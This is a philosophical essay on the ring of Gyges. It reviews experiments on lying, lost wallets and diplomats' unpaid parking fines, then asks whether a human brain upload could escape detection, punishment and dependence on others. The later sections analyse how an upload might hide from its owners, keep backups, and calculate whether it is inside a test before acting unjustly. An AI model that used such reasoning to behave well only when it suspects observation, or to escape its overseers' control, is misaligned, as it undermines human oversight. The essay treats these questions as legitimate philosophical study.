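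The share of students who claimed 5 francs was about 18.3 percentage points higher than honest reporting would produce. This excess misses people who would have claimed the maximum whatever they rolled but happened to roll a 5, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi multiply it by 6/5 and get 22 per cent. At most about a fifth of the students, therefore, claimed the maximum regardless of their roll, as Glaucon would expect everyone to do.

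More students also claimed 4 francs than chance would predict. Some of them must have lied but still claimed a franc less than they could have. They may have thought that a 4 looked less suspicious than a 5, or felt less greedy claiming it.

The experimenters could still see what each student claimed, and might have suspected those who claimed 5. So in another version, they asked each student to take an envelope with five coins in it, keep as many as the die allowed and seal the rest in a second envelope. Of these students, 137 dropped the second envelope into a box at the door, so that nobody could connect them with what they had taken. Another 140 left theirs on the desk. About 33 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the second took all five coins, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

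Some people also take less than they could even when taking more would not require a lie. When the researchers let 34 students choose a payment without rolling a die, five took less than the full 5 francs. None chose zero, so modesty probably does not explain why some students reported a 6, which paid nothing.

Like the ring, the private die hides each liar completely. But it does not hide that somebody has lied, and the task lasts less than ten minutes.

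### Ninety studies in forty-seven countries

Researchers have since repeated the experiment with dice, coins and coloured balls. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 such studies, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries, and put the results on a common scale. An honest group averages 0 on this scale, and a group in which everyone claims the maximum averages 1. The average across the studies was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If payments ranged evenly from nothing to $1, an honest group would average 50 cents each, and the typical group would average about 62 cents.

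The amount of money at stake made little difference, although the most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50. But this may be because people were not quite sure they would get away with it. Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy tested this in *Incentives and Cheating* (2017) with two games. In the first, people rolled a die in private and won a prize if they reported a 5. Raising the prize did not produce more lies. In the second, they thought of a number, then rolled the die and said whether it matched. This game is closer to the ring, because the number existed only in the player's head and even a hidden camera could not have exposed a lie. More people lied in this game, and a larger prize generally led more of them to lie.

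Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments, with more than 1,600 participants, to find out why people lie so little. In one comparison, participants who drew their number on a computer, where the researchers could check it afterwards, exaggerated less than those who drew it unseen. Another comparison varied the chance of winning, because a person who claims to have won looks less suspicious when most people win. When the researchers raised that chance from 10 to 60 per cent, the share of losers who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points.

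Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want to be honest and also want others to think them honest. In a simple version of their model, lying makes a person worse off by a fixed amount, which is close to the conscience term c, and by a further amount that grows with the chance that somebody who makes his claim is lying. Suppose a man gains 4 by lying but loses 2 from the lie itself. He would lose another 5 if others were certain he was lying, but 60 per cent of the people who make his claim are lying, so he loses 3 from suspicion. His total loss of 5 exceeds his gain of 4, so he tells the truth. If he had the ring and nobody ever heard of his claim, he would lose only 2, so he would lie.

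If this model is right, the private die makes people look more honest than they would be with the ring. The students with the sealed envelopes are evidence against that, because nobody could suspect any one of them, yet they took barely more than the others. But that comparison included only 277 students, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

### How many people lie

The die-roll results suggest how much money a group claims dishonestly, but give only rough estimates of how many people lie. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) compared 558 experiments of four kinds. About 52 per cent of participants lied about die rolls and 30 per cent about coin tosses, while 48 per cent exaggerated how many number puzzles they had solved. In message games like Gneezy's, 51 per cent lied to the other player, although the experimenters could see who lied. Men lied slightly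 more often than women (42 per cent against 38), and younger people somewhat more often than older ones.

These averages are less reliable than they look. In *Meaningless Means #3*, on the blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2023) examined some of the underlying experiments. In one, everyone had supposedly lied, but the result covered only participants who had chosen a game in which they could cheat over one in which they could not. The game that allowed cheating paid half as much, so an honest person had no reason to choose it. At the other extreme, 12 Franciscan nuns did not exaggerate their die rolls at all. In a project across 16 countries, people could lie about a coin to win a chocolate, and some of those who told the truth may not have wanted the chocolate. This single project counted as 48 separate experiments.

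After correcting two errors and repeating the calculation with stricter rules, Gerlach and colleagues got 50 per cent for dice and still 30 per cent for coins. They accept that such averages depend on which people and rewards researchers happened to choose. We therefore cannot use any percentage from these studies as the share of people who would misuse the ring, but we can much more safely say that many people lie when they can do so without risk and many do not.

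Claims about what makes people more or less honest are less reliable than the finding that some people stay honest in private. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) examined 286 statistical tests from 99 of the articles that Gerlach and colleagues had used. He estimated that only about 38 per cent of the significant results would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly, and he found signs that journals had mostly received or accepted significant results. The finding that some people stay honest in private is less affected because it appears in the raw totals of almost every large study.

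In a newer test, which is more convincing because of its size, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a tax game for real money. They asked most of them to take one of 21 honesty oaths before declaring their income. Ten of the oaths increased honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. Some oaths evidently affect people even without the threat of punishment, contrary to Hobbes's view that covenants without the sword are only words.

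### Lost wallets and unguarded newspapers

People might behave differently with a stranger's property than in a situation as odd as a laboratory die roll. In a study published in 2019, Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. An assistant told the person at the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or other public place that he had found a wallet in the street, then left in a hurry. The wallet was a clear plastic case with a shopping list, a key and business cards with the owner's email address. Some wallets also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

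The researchers counted a wallet as reported if somebody wrote to the owner within 100 days. On average, people reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. Money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland the researchers also used wallets containing $94.15:

| Money in the wallet | Share reported |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
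| $13.45 | 61% |
| $94.15 | 72% |

Most people, and most of the economists the researchers asked, had expected the opposite. In the simple model, more money in the wallet means a larger gain g from keeping it, and so more theft. For the result to fit the model, something that weighs against keeping the wallet must grow faster than g. Cohn and colleagues suggest that keeping a full wallet feels more like stealing, and that people do not want to think of themselves as thieves. They also think that people care about the owner. When the researchers removed the key, which was useful only to the owner, the share of people who tried to return the wallet fell by about nine percentage points.

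Fear of punishment could produce the same pattern, since the owner of a full wallet is more likely to come looking for it. The researchers found no sign that security cameras, the presence of other people or stricter laws on lost property explained the pattern. But unlike Gyges with his ring, the person at the counter could be identified, because a stranger had seen his face and knew where he worked.

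Critics object mainly to using emails to measure honesty. An employee who locks the wallet in a drawer and waits for the owner to return is counted the same as one who steals it. In 2023 Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the study in China and also checked whether they could get the wallets back. They received about as few emails as Cohn and colleagues had, but recovered many more wallets than they got emails about. Comparing honesty across countries by email rates is therefore risky. The objection is weaker against comparisons of full and empty wallets within a country, but it still applies. An employee who ignores an empty wallet may simply be lazy, so part of the difference may arise because people take more trouble over money, not because they are more honest about it.

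People were less honest when buying newspapers. Gerald Pruckner and Rupert Sausgruber observed customers who took a paper from an open box and were supposed to put the price into a cash box beside it. According to Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, little more than 30 per cent paid anything, and on average people paid a third of the price. People need not feel like thieves for long after taking a newspaper, and the publisher is harder to picture than a man who has lost his key.

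### Diplomats who did not have to pay

The people in these studies escaped punishment because nobody could find out what they had done. Diplomats at the United Nations in New York, like a tyrant who robs his subjects openly, once escaped it even though their offenses were visible. Police ticketed their illegally parked cars, but the city could not make them pay because they had diplomatic immunity.

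The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel used the city's records to see what diplomats from about 150 countries did with this freedom. Between late 1997 and late 2002, the diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines of over $18 million. Kuwait's diplomats averaged roughly 250 unpaid tickets each per year, about one for every working day, while those from Sweden, Norway and Canada had none. Diplomats from countries that surveys rated as more corrupt generally had more. Fisman and Miguel took this to mean that officials bring their home country's norms with them, since they all faced the same streets and the same lack of penalties.

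In 2002 the authorities gained the right to confiscate the diplomatic plates of cars with unpaid tickets, and unpaid violations fell by almost 98 per cent. The diplomats and their upbringing had not changed, so nearly all of the offending had depended on impunity.

The heaviest offenders account for most of the total, so that figure does not mean that 98 per cent of diplomats would break the law if they could. Many had parked legally throughout and had nothing to change when the new penalties came in. If Glaucon means that everybody breaks rules when they safely can, the Norwegians are a counterexample, at least for parking. But the drop in 2002 strongly supports the weaker claim that many people keep a rule only because of the penalty.

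The role of home norms is less certain. Countries do not pick their diplomats at random, and diplomats whose embassy has its own garage have less need to park illegally. Immunity removed only the city's penalties, so a Swedish diplomat may also have had more to fear from Stockholm than from New York. A newspaper at home could embarrass him, and his ministry could recall him. To the extent that diplomats from well-run countries still had to answer to their own governments, the study overstates how much conscience restrained them.

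### Eyes on the wall and real observers

If people behave well mainly because someone might see them, even a picture of eyes might make them behave better. In 2006 Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts tested this in a university coffee room in Newcastle, where staff paid for their drinks through an honesty box. They put a picture of eyes above the price list in some weeks and a picture of flowers in others. People paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes.

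Later evidence is mixed. In 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined the experiments on generosity and found no evidence that pictures of eyes make people give more. In 2019 Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox looked at wrongdoing, such as littering and theft, and found that pictures of eyes reduced the risk of it by 35 per cent across 15 experiments. Perhaps people fear disapproval for stealing more than they hope for praise for giving. But 15 experiments are not many, and the early experiments on generosity also seemed to show an effect until researchers ran more.

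Real observers do have a small effect on average. In 2018, Alex Bradley, Claire Lawrence and Eamonn Ferguson combined 134 samples and found that people were somewhat more generous and cooperative when others could see them. The correlation was 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. If people did good only to be seen, the correlation should have been far larger.

The Trade-Off Game, in which Capraro and colleagues labelled an equal division "fair" for half of the participants, allows a closer look. The pooled estimates convert to these shares of people who chose the equal division:

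| | No label | Labelled "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| **Private choice** | 45% | 59% |
| **Public choice** | 42% | 61% |

Without the label, an audience did not make people choose equality more often. The label raised the rate of equal choices by about 14 percentage points in private and 19 in public. The difference between these effects was not significant overall, but it was significant in the larger of the two experiments among participants who had answered every question about the rules correctly. An audience may therefore matter a little to people who understand that others will see their choice.

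In the later game, participants also decided how much of the money entrusted to them to return. Among participants who had chosen in private with the label, those who took the "fair" option returned about 5 percentage points more of the money than the others. Their private choice partly predicted how they would treat the next person, which is hard to explain if they took the "fair" option only for show.

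Capraro and colleagues leave open why the label works in private. People may want to do what is right, or they may habitually act as if others will find out what they do, because others usually do. A man with that habit might still be fair when he first got the ring, but less so once he had learned what it could do.

One experiment came closer to the shepherd's experience by making people feel invisible. At the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm in 2015, Arvid Guterstam and colleagues fitted people with video goggles that showed empty space where their bodies should have been. The Wiener Zeitung reports that 125 people took part. When they stood in front of an audience of strangers, their hearts beat more slowly and they reported less stress if they felt invisible. The researchers hoped to use the illusion to treat social anxiety. Feeling calmer in front of a crowd might also make a thief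 bolder, but the researchers left the illusion's effect on moral choices to later studies.

### How far these people were from Gyges

The most that anyone could gain in the private die rolls was $50, far less than the kingdom the shepherd gained. Abeler and colleagues estimated in two ways how claims change with the size of the reward. Across different studies, each extra dollar lowered the average claim on their scale by 0.005. Across versions of the same study, it raised the average by 0.003. If these trends continued in a straight line, adding about $47 to the reward would make a group perfectly honest by the first estimate, and adding about $255 would make everyone claim the maximum by the second. Neither is believable, so we can learn little from a trend over $50 about what people would do to gain a kingdom. The results from the wallets with $94 in them are encouraging, but only for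 sums up to that amount.

Participants may also have doubted that they were safe from being caught. Gerlach and colleagues found that fewer people lied about dice and puzzles when researchers could trace individual answers, often secretly. They also found less lying in experiments that deceived participants about some part of the procedure. Participants who suspected a trick may also have suspected a hidden camera, which would make people in experiments look more honest than ring-bearers, who have no reason to fear being watched.

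The behaviour of students who returned to the Zurich laboratory fits that explanation. Of the 111 who took part a second time, 77 per cent claimed 4 or 5 francs, compared with 52 per cent the first time. They had learned that nobody came after them, or perhaps that lying did not trouble them much. Some were still honest. Among the 25 students who claimed 3 francs or less on their second visit, the claims from the first visit were spread almost as evenly as rolls of a fair die. Other honest students must have rolled a 4 or a 5, and including them brings the honest share to about 35 per cent.

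Experience does not always have this effect. Across the studies that Abeler and colleagues collected, people who reported many times claimed less on average. Accomplices may matter too, as the queen did to the shepherd. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021) combines 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in tasks where they could lie together. People lied more when their partners did and as the task went on. All these changes took place over minutes or a few visits, so they are weak evidence of how someone would behave after wearing the ring for twenty years.

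Most participants also returned the same day to families, friends and employers who could still praise, blame or dismiss them. Ten minutes of lying about a die is too short to change a student's character, and a student who tells the truth may be relying on habits that the rest of his life maintains. The diplomats come closest to having Gyges' ring for good, since some of them could ignore the city's parking fines for years. But they still had colleagues and careers to think of, and their immunity tempted them only to park illegally.

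## Which external checks an upload could escape

Unlike the diplomats in New York, an upload, or working copy of a human mind, might have no career, no superiors and no body.

Nobody can make an upload yet. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away. Researchers have got furthest with small animals. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 model neurons from the wiring diagram of one fruit fly, and it steered a simulated body to 95 per cent of the odour sources around it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

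Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may write just as he did, but if asked about a childhood memory he never wrote down, it will probably make up an answer.

Suppose a man has lived honestly among other people and never had the chance to steal unseen. A model that reproduced his past behaviour would not steal, but that would not show what he would do with the ring, because his past contains no such case. A working copy of his mind has to be an emulation, meaning that it contains whatever kept him honest, even if that was only the fear of getting caught.

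### What the ring leaves in place

The ring directly removes only one external check, detection. An upload might escape the others as well, but each requires something different.

| Check | What the ring does | What an upload would need |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Hides the wearer's body | A computer that nobody else can inspect, and no traces elsewhere |
| Punishment | Prevents it while the culprit is unknown | Hardware that nobody else can seize or switch off |
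| Loss of reputation | Prevents it while the culprit is unknown | No need for anyone's trust, or a way to hide its character |
| Loss of help | Nothing | Copies or machines that do the work other people used to do |
| Death at others' hands | Makes the wearer harder to hit | Backups that nobody else can reach |

Death from old age is not a check in this sense, because it comes to just and unjust people alike.

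An upload that met all these conditions would be a harder case than Gyges for anyone arguing that justice benefits the just person. It could rob people openly, and it would have the irresistible power that Hobbes attributed to God.

### Hiding, and staying out of reach

An upload could not escape detection without first controlling the computer it runs on, because whoever runs the machine can read its memory. Hacking other people's computers would not help much. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) estimates that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on a network of hacked personal computers. But that estimate is for a mind that needs 10¹³ calculations a second, and Sotala's range for an upload at human speed starts at 10¹⁸. At that minimum, the whole network would run one upload at about an eighth of human speed, and any owner could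 unplug their part of it.

An upload that controls its computer can hide only its thoughts and plans. If it empties a bank account, the bank notices, and its messages leave records on other people's machines. An invisible thief has the same problem, because people can still see that something is missing.

Speed could help an upload hide what it has done. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write that digital minds could probably run thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, an upload would have almost six weeks to think about each hour of a detective's work. Shulman and Bostrom also cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that doubling the speed takes about twice as much hardware, up to speeds well beyond the human. Running a thousand times faster might therefore take about a thousand times the hardware, which is difficult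 to buy and power in secret.

Sotala warns that speed may cost more than that. If a program can divide 95 per cent of its work among many processors and has to do the rest in sequence, a thousand processors make it faster by a factor of only

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/1000) ≈ 20.

Even after others identify an upload, it may avoid punishment if they cannot reach it or its property. Sotala suggests that the law might treat an upload as the same person as before uploading, which would let it keep its property. But the upload would then want courts to protect that property, and a court strong enough to do so could also confiscate it. To escape this check, the upload would have to defend its property itself.

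### Backups

A backup is a stored copy from which an upload could restart if someone destroyed the running one. Suppose the upload's enemies have a 0.2 chance of finding each backup, independently of the others.

| Number of backups | Chance that they find all of them | Chance that they find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.89 |

More backups make the upload harder to kill but easier to capture, because someone could steal any one of them. Unless the upload had encrypted that backup, the thieves could run it, question it and learn where the others were. They could also punish it, which would matter to the original if it cared what happened to its copies.

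Whether backups remove an upload's fear of death depends partly on whether it believes it would survive as a copy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. An upload that agreed with the second group could still fear deletion, however many backups it had.

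Shulman is more interested in groups of related copies in which each copy would accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. He calls such a group a superorganism. He imagines a war in which one side could wipe out the other but would lose 90 per cent of its own people to retaliation. People who care about their own survival would each see this as a 90 per cent chance of dying. A superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies once it had built new hardware, so the threat of retaliation would hardly deter it.

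### Trust and other people's help

Reputation might restrain uploads more than it restrains humans. Copies share a character, so a customer who catches one cheating learns something about the others. An upload could choose its facial expressions, which would make blushes useless as a sign of honesty, but other people could ask to inspect its software before dealing with it. Uploads with nothing to hide would gain by agreeing, so a refusal would look suspicious, and only an upload that did not need partners could safely refuse. In Gauthier's terms, inspection would make it easier for constrained maximizers to find each other and harder for cheats to deceive them.

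At present, an upload would depend heavily on other people to supply electricity, replace broken chips and guard the building. It could do without them if its own copies did this work, using robots. Shulman thinks that copies of one saved mind could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. After a short period of work, a fresh copy of the same saved state would replace each one, before experience could change the old copy's loyalties. There might be one such copy for every other resident, which would allow the group to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

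The Lydian shepherd could not safely use copies of himself in place of other people's help. Each copy would be as ambitious as he was, know his plans and have as good a claim to the throne. Hobbes thought people were a danger to one another because they were roughly equal, and a man's copy is more nearly his equal than anyone else is. Shulman accepts that uploads who care mainly about themselves would rather escape than let anyone delete them. So copies can replace other people's help only for someone whose copies will serve a common aim, and a purely selfish person would struggle to produce such copies.

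In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that shared loyalty would extend very far even among more cooperative copies. Copies that do different jobs will adapt to those jobs, and finding and removing the resulting differences in values could be expensive. Teams and firms have always shared values more closely than nations. He thinks uploads could get most of the same benefits from property rights, contracts and trade. Before its creation, an upload would agree to start with certain resources and to end its life when it could no longer pay to keep running. It would also need the law to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving it. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a whole economy of emulations who compete for work and mostly earn little more than it costs to run them.

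Hanson therefore expects uploads to answer to courts, employers and creditors, while Shulman expects the members of a superorganism to answer to the group, which might itself answer to nobody. Shulman suggests that rival superorganisms could check each other by having joint teams of copies from each side inspect both territories. The teams would regularly revert to an earlier saved state so that neither side could use what they learned to plan an attack. This check would end if one superorganism defeated all its rivals.

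### Human self-interest with superhuman powers

Some writers on uploading think it would be reckless to let any upload get into such a position. They argue that a faithful copy of a human has human desires, but that someone can have those, as Stalin did, without caring about what other humans desire. Most people have a conscience, but they also look after themselves first, which is why every society has locks, police and courts. Copying a person into a computer doesn't change this, although it may give them speed, backups and the chance to improve their own mind.

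Police and courts can more or less control people of ordinary abilities, but they still leave many crimes unsolved. These writers conclude that only an enforcer more capable than the cleverest upload could hold uploads to the law. It would have to be an artificial intelligence that cared about everyone's good and wanted nothing for itself. Most uploads would need its protection as much as humans would, because whoever improved himself fastest could dominate the rest.

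The same writers argue that an ambitious upload might not be satisfied with a virtual palace, feasts and servants, even though these would take few resources and deprive nobody of anything, because dictators want more than comfort. They want security, obedience, the admiration of their rivals, the applause of crowds, and palaces for their relatives, some of whom would still be biological. Most of this requires power over other people's worlds as well as their own. Even dictators with fine houses rarely retire, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely.

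The point about enemies is weaker for an upload that nobody could hurt, since it could retire whenever it liked. But it would still want obedience and admiration. A simulated crowd might satisfy an upload that only wanted to hear applause, but not one that wanted its old rivals to know they had lost.

The argument's conclusion requires only a few bad uploads, so the many people who report their die rolls honestly do not refute it. Its remedy, an enforcer stronger than every upload, is harder to defend because that enforcer would itself be beyond every check. People would have to be very sure of its motives before they switched it on.

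### The case for familiar motives

Other people think an upload would be safer than most of the powerful minds humans might create. Sotala points out that perhaps only a narrow range of goals would lead to results people would welcome. A mind built from scratch could have almost any goal, whereas an upload would at least start with human goals, which people have thousands of years' experience judging.

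In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presents joint work with Shulman on using emulations to help build safe artificial general intelligence, a machine with a broad range of human mental abilities. She does not think a world with emulations would be a stable place to stop. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research because half-finished results would speed up work on dangerous AI, but it accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful to humanity.

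Both sides assume that the copy is faithful. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) write in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that researchers cannot yet turn images of brain tissue into models that reliably reproduce measured neural activity. They need to know more than the wiring, because chemical signals change how neurons respond. An upload with the right wiring but the wrong chemistry might have a kind man's memories without his kindness, and its motives would then be neither human nor familiar.

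If the copies are faithful, defenders can also reply that nobody has to rely on a single person. If researchers uploaded more than ten people, the decent ones could band together against the others, as people do now. Suppose one person in fifty is ruthless. A random group of ten would include at least one ruthless person about 18 per cent of the time, and a random group of a hundred would about 87 per cent of the time. But the chance that most of the ten are ruthless is less than one in ten million.

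So the decent uploads would almost certainly be in the majority, but that protects people only if the uploads stay roughly equal in power. If one upload can make itself a thousand times faster before the others notice, the majority offers no protection. The first people uploaded also wouldn't be chosen at random. Those who pushed to go first might be unusually ambitious, though Shulman hopes that careful selection and testing would favour benevolent people instead.

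### An upload that belongs to someone else

An upload has these advantages only if it controls its own hardware. If somebody else owns the computer, the upload has less privacy than any human. The owner can pause it mid-thought, copy it, read its software and delete it. Shulman describes how an employer could save a worker's mind at its freshest, run a copy for a task that takes less than an hour, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead owners to frequently erase outdated minds and replace them with more productive ones.

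Owners could also investigate an upload's character. Shulman mentions exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. An owner could do what Glaucon could only imagine, and give a copy of a just man a simulated ring. Suppose the man would steal in one such situation out of fifty. A single trial would probably reveal nothing. If the owner put 200 copies through slightly different situations, and their choices were independent, the chance that at least one would steal is

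1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

The owner would be the ring-bearer, because he might escape every external check while the copies were subject to all of them. He could torture a copy, delete it and restore a version with no memory of the torture. The upload would be in much the same position as Hume's rational creatures, who were too weak to make humans feel their anger.

### Whether an upload could know that nobody is watching

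The shepherd tested his ring by turning it and listening to the men beside him. An upload could not run a test that convincing. Everything it saw or heard would reach it through a computer, and someone might be running that computer inside another one and feeding it false reports. It might remember building the computer with its own robots, but a copy in a staged situation would have the same memory.

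Suppose an upload knows that someone tests 99 copies for every one that goes free, and that all of them have the same memories and see the same things. It should then think there is a 99 per cent chance that it is in a test. This changes the simple model of the choice, because a theft in a test brings no real gain. Let p be the chance that it is in a test, g what it would gain by stealing if it were free, and L what it would lose by stealing in a test. If it cares only about gain, it steals when

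(1 − p)g > pL, or p < g/(g + L).

If the loss L is 1,000, the upload refuses a gain of 100 if it thinks the chance p of a test is above 0.09. It refuses a kingdom worth 10,000 only if it thinks p is above 0.91. All 100 copies in the example would refuse both, including the one that was free. An upload that knew of no such tests might put p much lower, and it would then refuse the gain of 100 but take the kingdom.

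A long silence would give a fast upload little assurance that no one was watching. At a thousand times human speed, it would experience a century in about five weeks of outside time, and an observer might easily wait that long. It could commit small wrongs to see whether anyone reacted, but an observer interested in large ones might let them pass.

If nobody is watching, an upload's doubt about whether it is being watched is not an external check. It is like the fear Epicurus described, which can trouble a thief whether or not anyone is looking for him. The doubt also gives the upload a reason to please whoever might be watching, which may not be a reason to be just. Shulman's tests are meant to measure loyalty, so a tyrant could stage a scene in which he ordered a massacre and delete every copy that refused. Adeimantus' clever young man had a similar reason to please the gods.

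Humans cannot prove that no god or hidden camera is watching them either, and most seldom worry about it. An upload would have more reason to worry, because it would know that someone had already copied its mind at least once. But the worry would not restrain an upload that did not care about being deleted or was too confident to take it seriously.

To pose Glaucon's challenge, we need only imagine an upload that knows nobody is watching and nobody could do anything about what it does, just as Glaucon imagined a ring that never failed. Some real uploads might one day come close to this if they gained control of their hardware and everything needed to keep it running. Uploading alone would not give them that control, since the first person uploaded would probably wake up on a computer that belonged to somebody else.

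## Whether an unaccountable upload would stay just

Suppose someone makes a faithful upload of a retired schoolteacher and leaves her motives unchanged. She has told small lies and once kept a library book, but she has never done anyone serious harm. She pays her taxes, and her neighbours trust her with their keys. The upload comes to control its own hardware, power supply and backups, until no external check applies to it. It has her memories and character, so the question is what she would do in its position.

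The upload could empty bank accounts, read anyone's letters and take over the computers on which other uploads run. Nobody could stop her, and she knows it. Her good record is a poor guide to what she will do now, because external checks helped to produce it.

### Whether she still needs other people

On the bargain view, an unaccountable upload has no reason to be just. Hobbes's confederates have nothing to offer her, and everyone else is as powerless against her as Hume's weak rational creatures were against their masters. She would owe them only gentle treatment, which would protect other uploads better than it protects humans. A farmer survives losing a field, but an upload stops running when it loses its hardware, and a gentle master would hardly take that away.

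Nobody can kill the teacher, so she has no reason to share the fear of Plato's slave-owner. A tyrant's conflicting desires would still trouble him if he were uploaded, but her desires are modest. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of the first proof, non-philosophers can be as happy as philosophers if they are fortunate enough not to notice any risk to their good fortune. Few humans are that fortunate, but the teacher has looked for risks and found none.

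Plato's account still leaves her one danger. According to the encyclopedia, even a philosopher may lose the capacity to do what is best if circumstances keep her from the thought and action that maintain it. Someone who lives alone for centuries has no debts to repay and no friends to advise, so she might forget how to do either well.

A faithful copy of a sociable woman would also be lonely. The teacher could get some company by ordering people to visit her. But people who know she can delete them will say what they think she wants to hear, so she would learn nothing about her poems from their praise.

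To hear what her friends really think, an upload would have to let them disagree with her and leave. If she needs their company, their freedom to leave is an external check on her. She therefore stays unaccountable only if she can do without such friends or if they never find out how she treats other people.

Suppose an upload shares a virtual house with twelve friends, deals honestly with them and robs a million strangers. If her friends know and do not mind, she still has company, but only that of people who tolerate robbery. If they would mind, she has to lie whenever they ask how she spends her days. Spies and adulterers live this way for years, and some of them seem to bear it well. But a woman who has always told her sister everything would feel the loss, so her need for honest conversation gives her some reason not to rob strangers. That reason is only as strong as her dislike of keeping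 secrets, and it has nothing to do with what the strangers suffer.

She could also talk to copies of herself, from whom she would have little to hide. But they would share her blind spots, so she would need to ask someone else whether she had become unjust. Or she could edit herself to stop feeling lonely. The assumption that her motives are unedited rules this out here, but a real upload in her position could do it.

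### Whether her conscience would last

On her first day as an upload, the teacher would be as ashamed to rob anyone as she was the day before. Only someone who had been good purely for show would start robbing people at once. It is much less clear whether she would still be ashamed after three hundred years without praise or blame from anyone.

The diplomats who could ignore New York's parking fines provide some evidence, because researchers can follow them over several years. *Caught in the Act but not Punished* (Jensenius and Wood, 2016) examines the records of 1,995 diplomats to see whether the restraint they had brought from home wore off, which the paper calls "constraint decay". It sorts their home countries into four groups according to how far the law binds powerful people there.

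| Home countries | Diplomats who never left a ticket unpaid | Diplomats who averaged more than one unpaid ticket a month |
|---|---|---|
| Strong rule of law (such as Germany and Japan) | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| Somewhat weaker (such as Italy and South Korea) | 77.3% | 5.7% |
| Uncertain (such as India and Russia) | 79.5% | 8.7% |
| Leaders largely above the law (such as Kenya and Kuwait) | 61.2% | 17.2% |

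Few newcomers from any group left tickets unpaid in their first three months. Diplomats from the last two groups then began to offend more, while those from the first two did so only after six to twelve months, and gradually. Among repeat offenders from the first group, the average gap was 8.1 months between the first and second unpaid tickets and 5.2 months between the second and third. The shorter second gap may mean that conscience weakens with each offence, but that average covers only people who went on to a third ticket, and they may have been quicker to offend from the start.

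Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, also found that diplomats left more tickets unpaid the longer they stayed. They put the increase at 8.4 per cent for each additional month, but their calculation uses the logarithm of time, so the same figure means that doubling a diplomat's stay adds only about 6 per cent. At 8.4 per cent a month, a diplomat would leave more than a hundred times as many tickets unpaid in his sixtieth month as in his first. On the logarithmic reading he would leave about 41 per cent more, which is far easier to believe.

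Unpaid tickets grew fastest in percentage terms among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, though from a very low level, as one would expect if good norms weaken where nobody enforces them. But when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with himself at other times, the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant.

Jensenius and Wood describe two ways restraint can wear off. A person may break a rule and find that nothing happens, or may watch other people break it. It is in the teacher's favour that she has nobody to watch, so she could lose her restraint only by first doing something she believed was wrong. But Jensenius and Wood also expect restraint to fade faster in people with weak ties to home, because nobody refreshes their norms. The teacher's ties would be as weak as possible, though their data could not test this effect.

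Migrants usually live in their new surroundings for longer than diplomats do. *How Durable are Social Norms?* (Helliwell, Wang and Xu, 2014) used surveys from more than 130 countries that asked whether most people can be trusted. The share who said yes ranged from 6.7 per cent in Lebanon to 63 per cent in Denmark. Migrants' answers mainly followed those of people in their new country, but trust in their country of birth still had about a third as much influence. Migrants also gave to charity about as often as their new neighbours did, though the habits of their birthplace had a smaller influence.

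The migrants' confidence in the courts, police and government of their new country showed no influence from the old one, so they had not simply failed to notice where they were. Helliwell and colleagues also found that distrust from a low-trust country lasted better than trust from a high-trust one, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the difference is real, it is discouraging for anyone who hopes that good norms will survive a move to worse surroundings.

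Trusting people differs from treating them justly, though Helliwell and colleagues cite evidence that people return more lost wallets in countries where trust is high. The surveys also did not record when people migrated, so they cannot show how fast the old attitudes faded or whether they would ever disappear. Helliwell and colleagues mention a study of Americans whose trust still resembled that of the countries their grandparents came from. A norm can evidently outlast a human lifetime, at least in families that keep teaching it.

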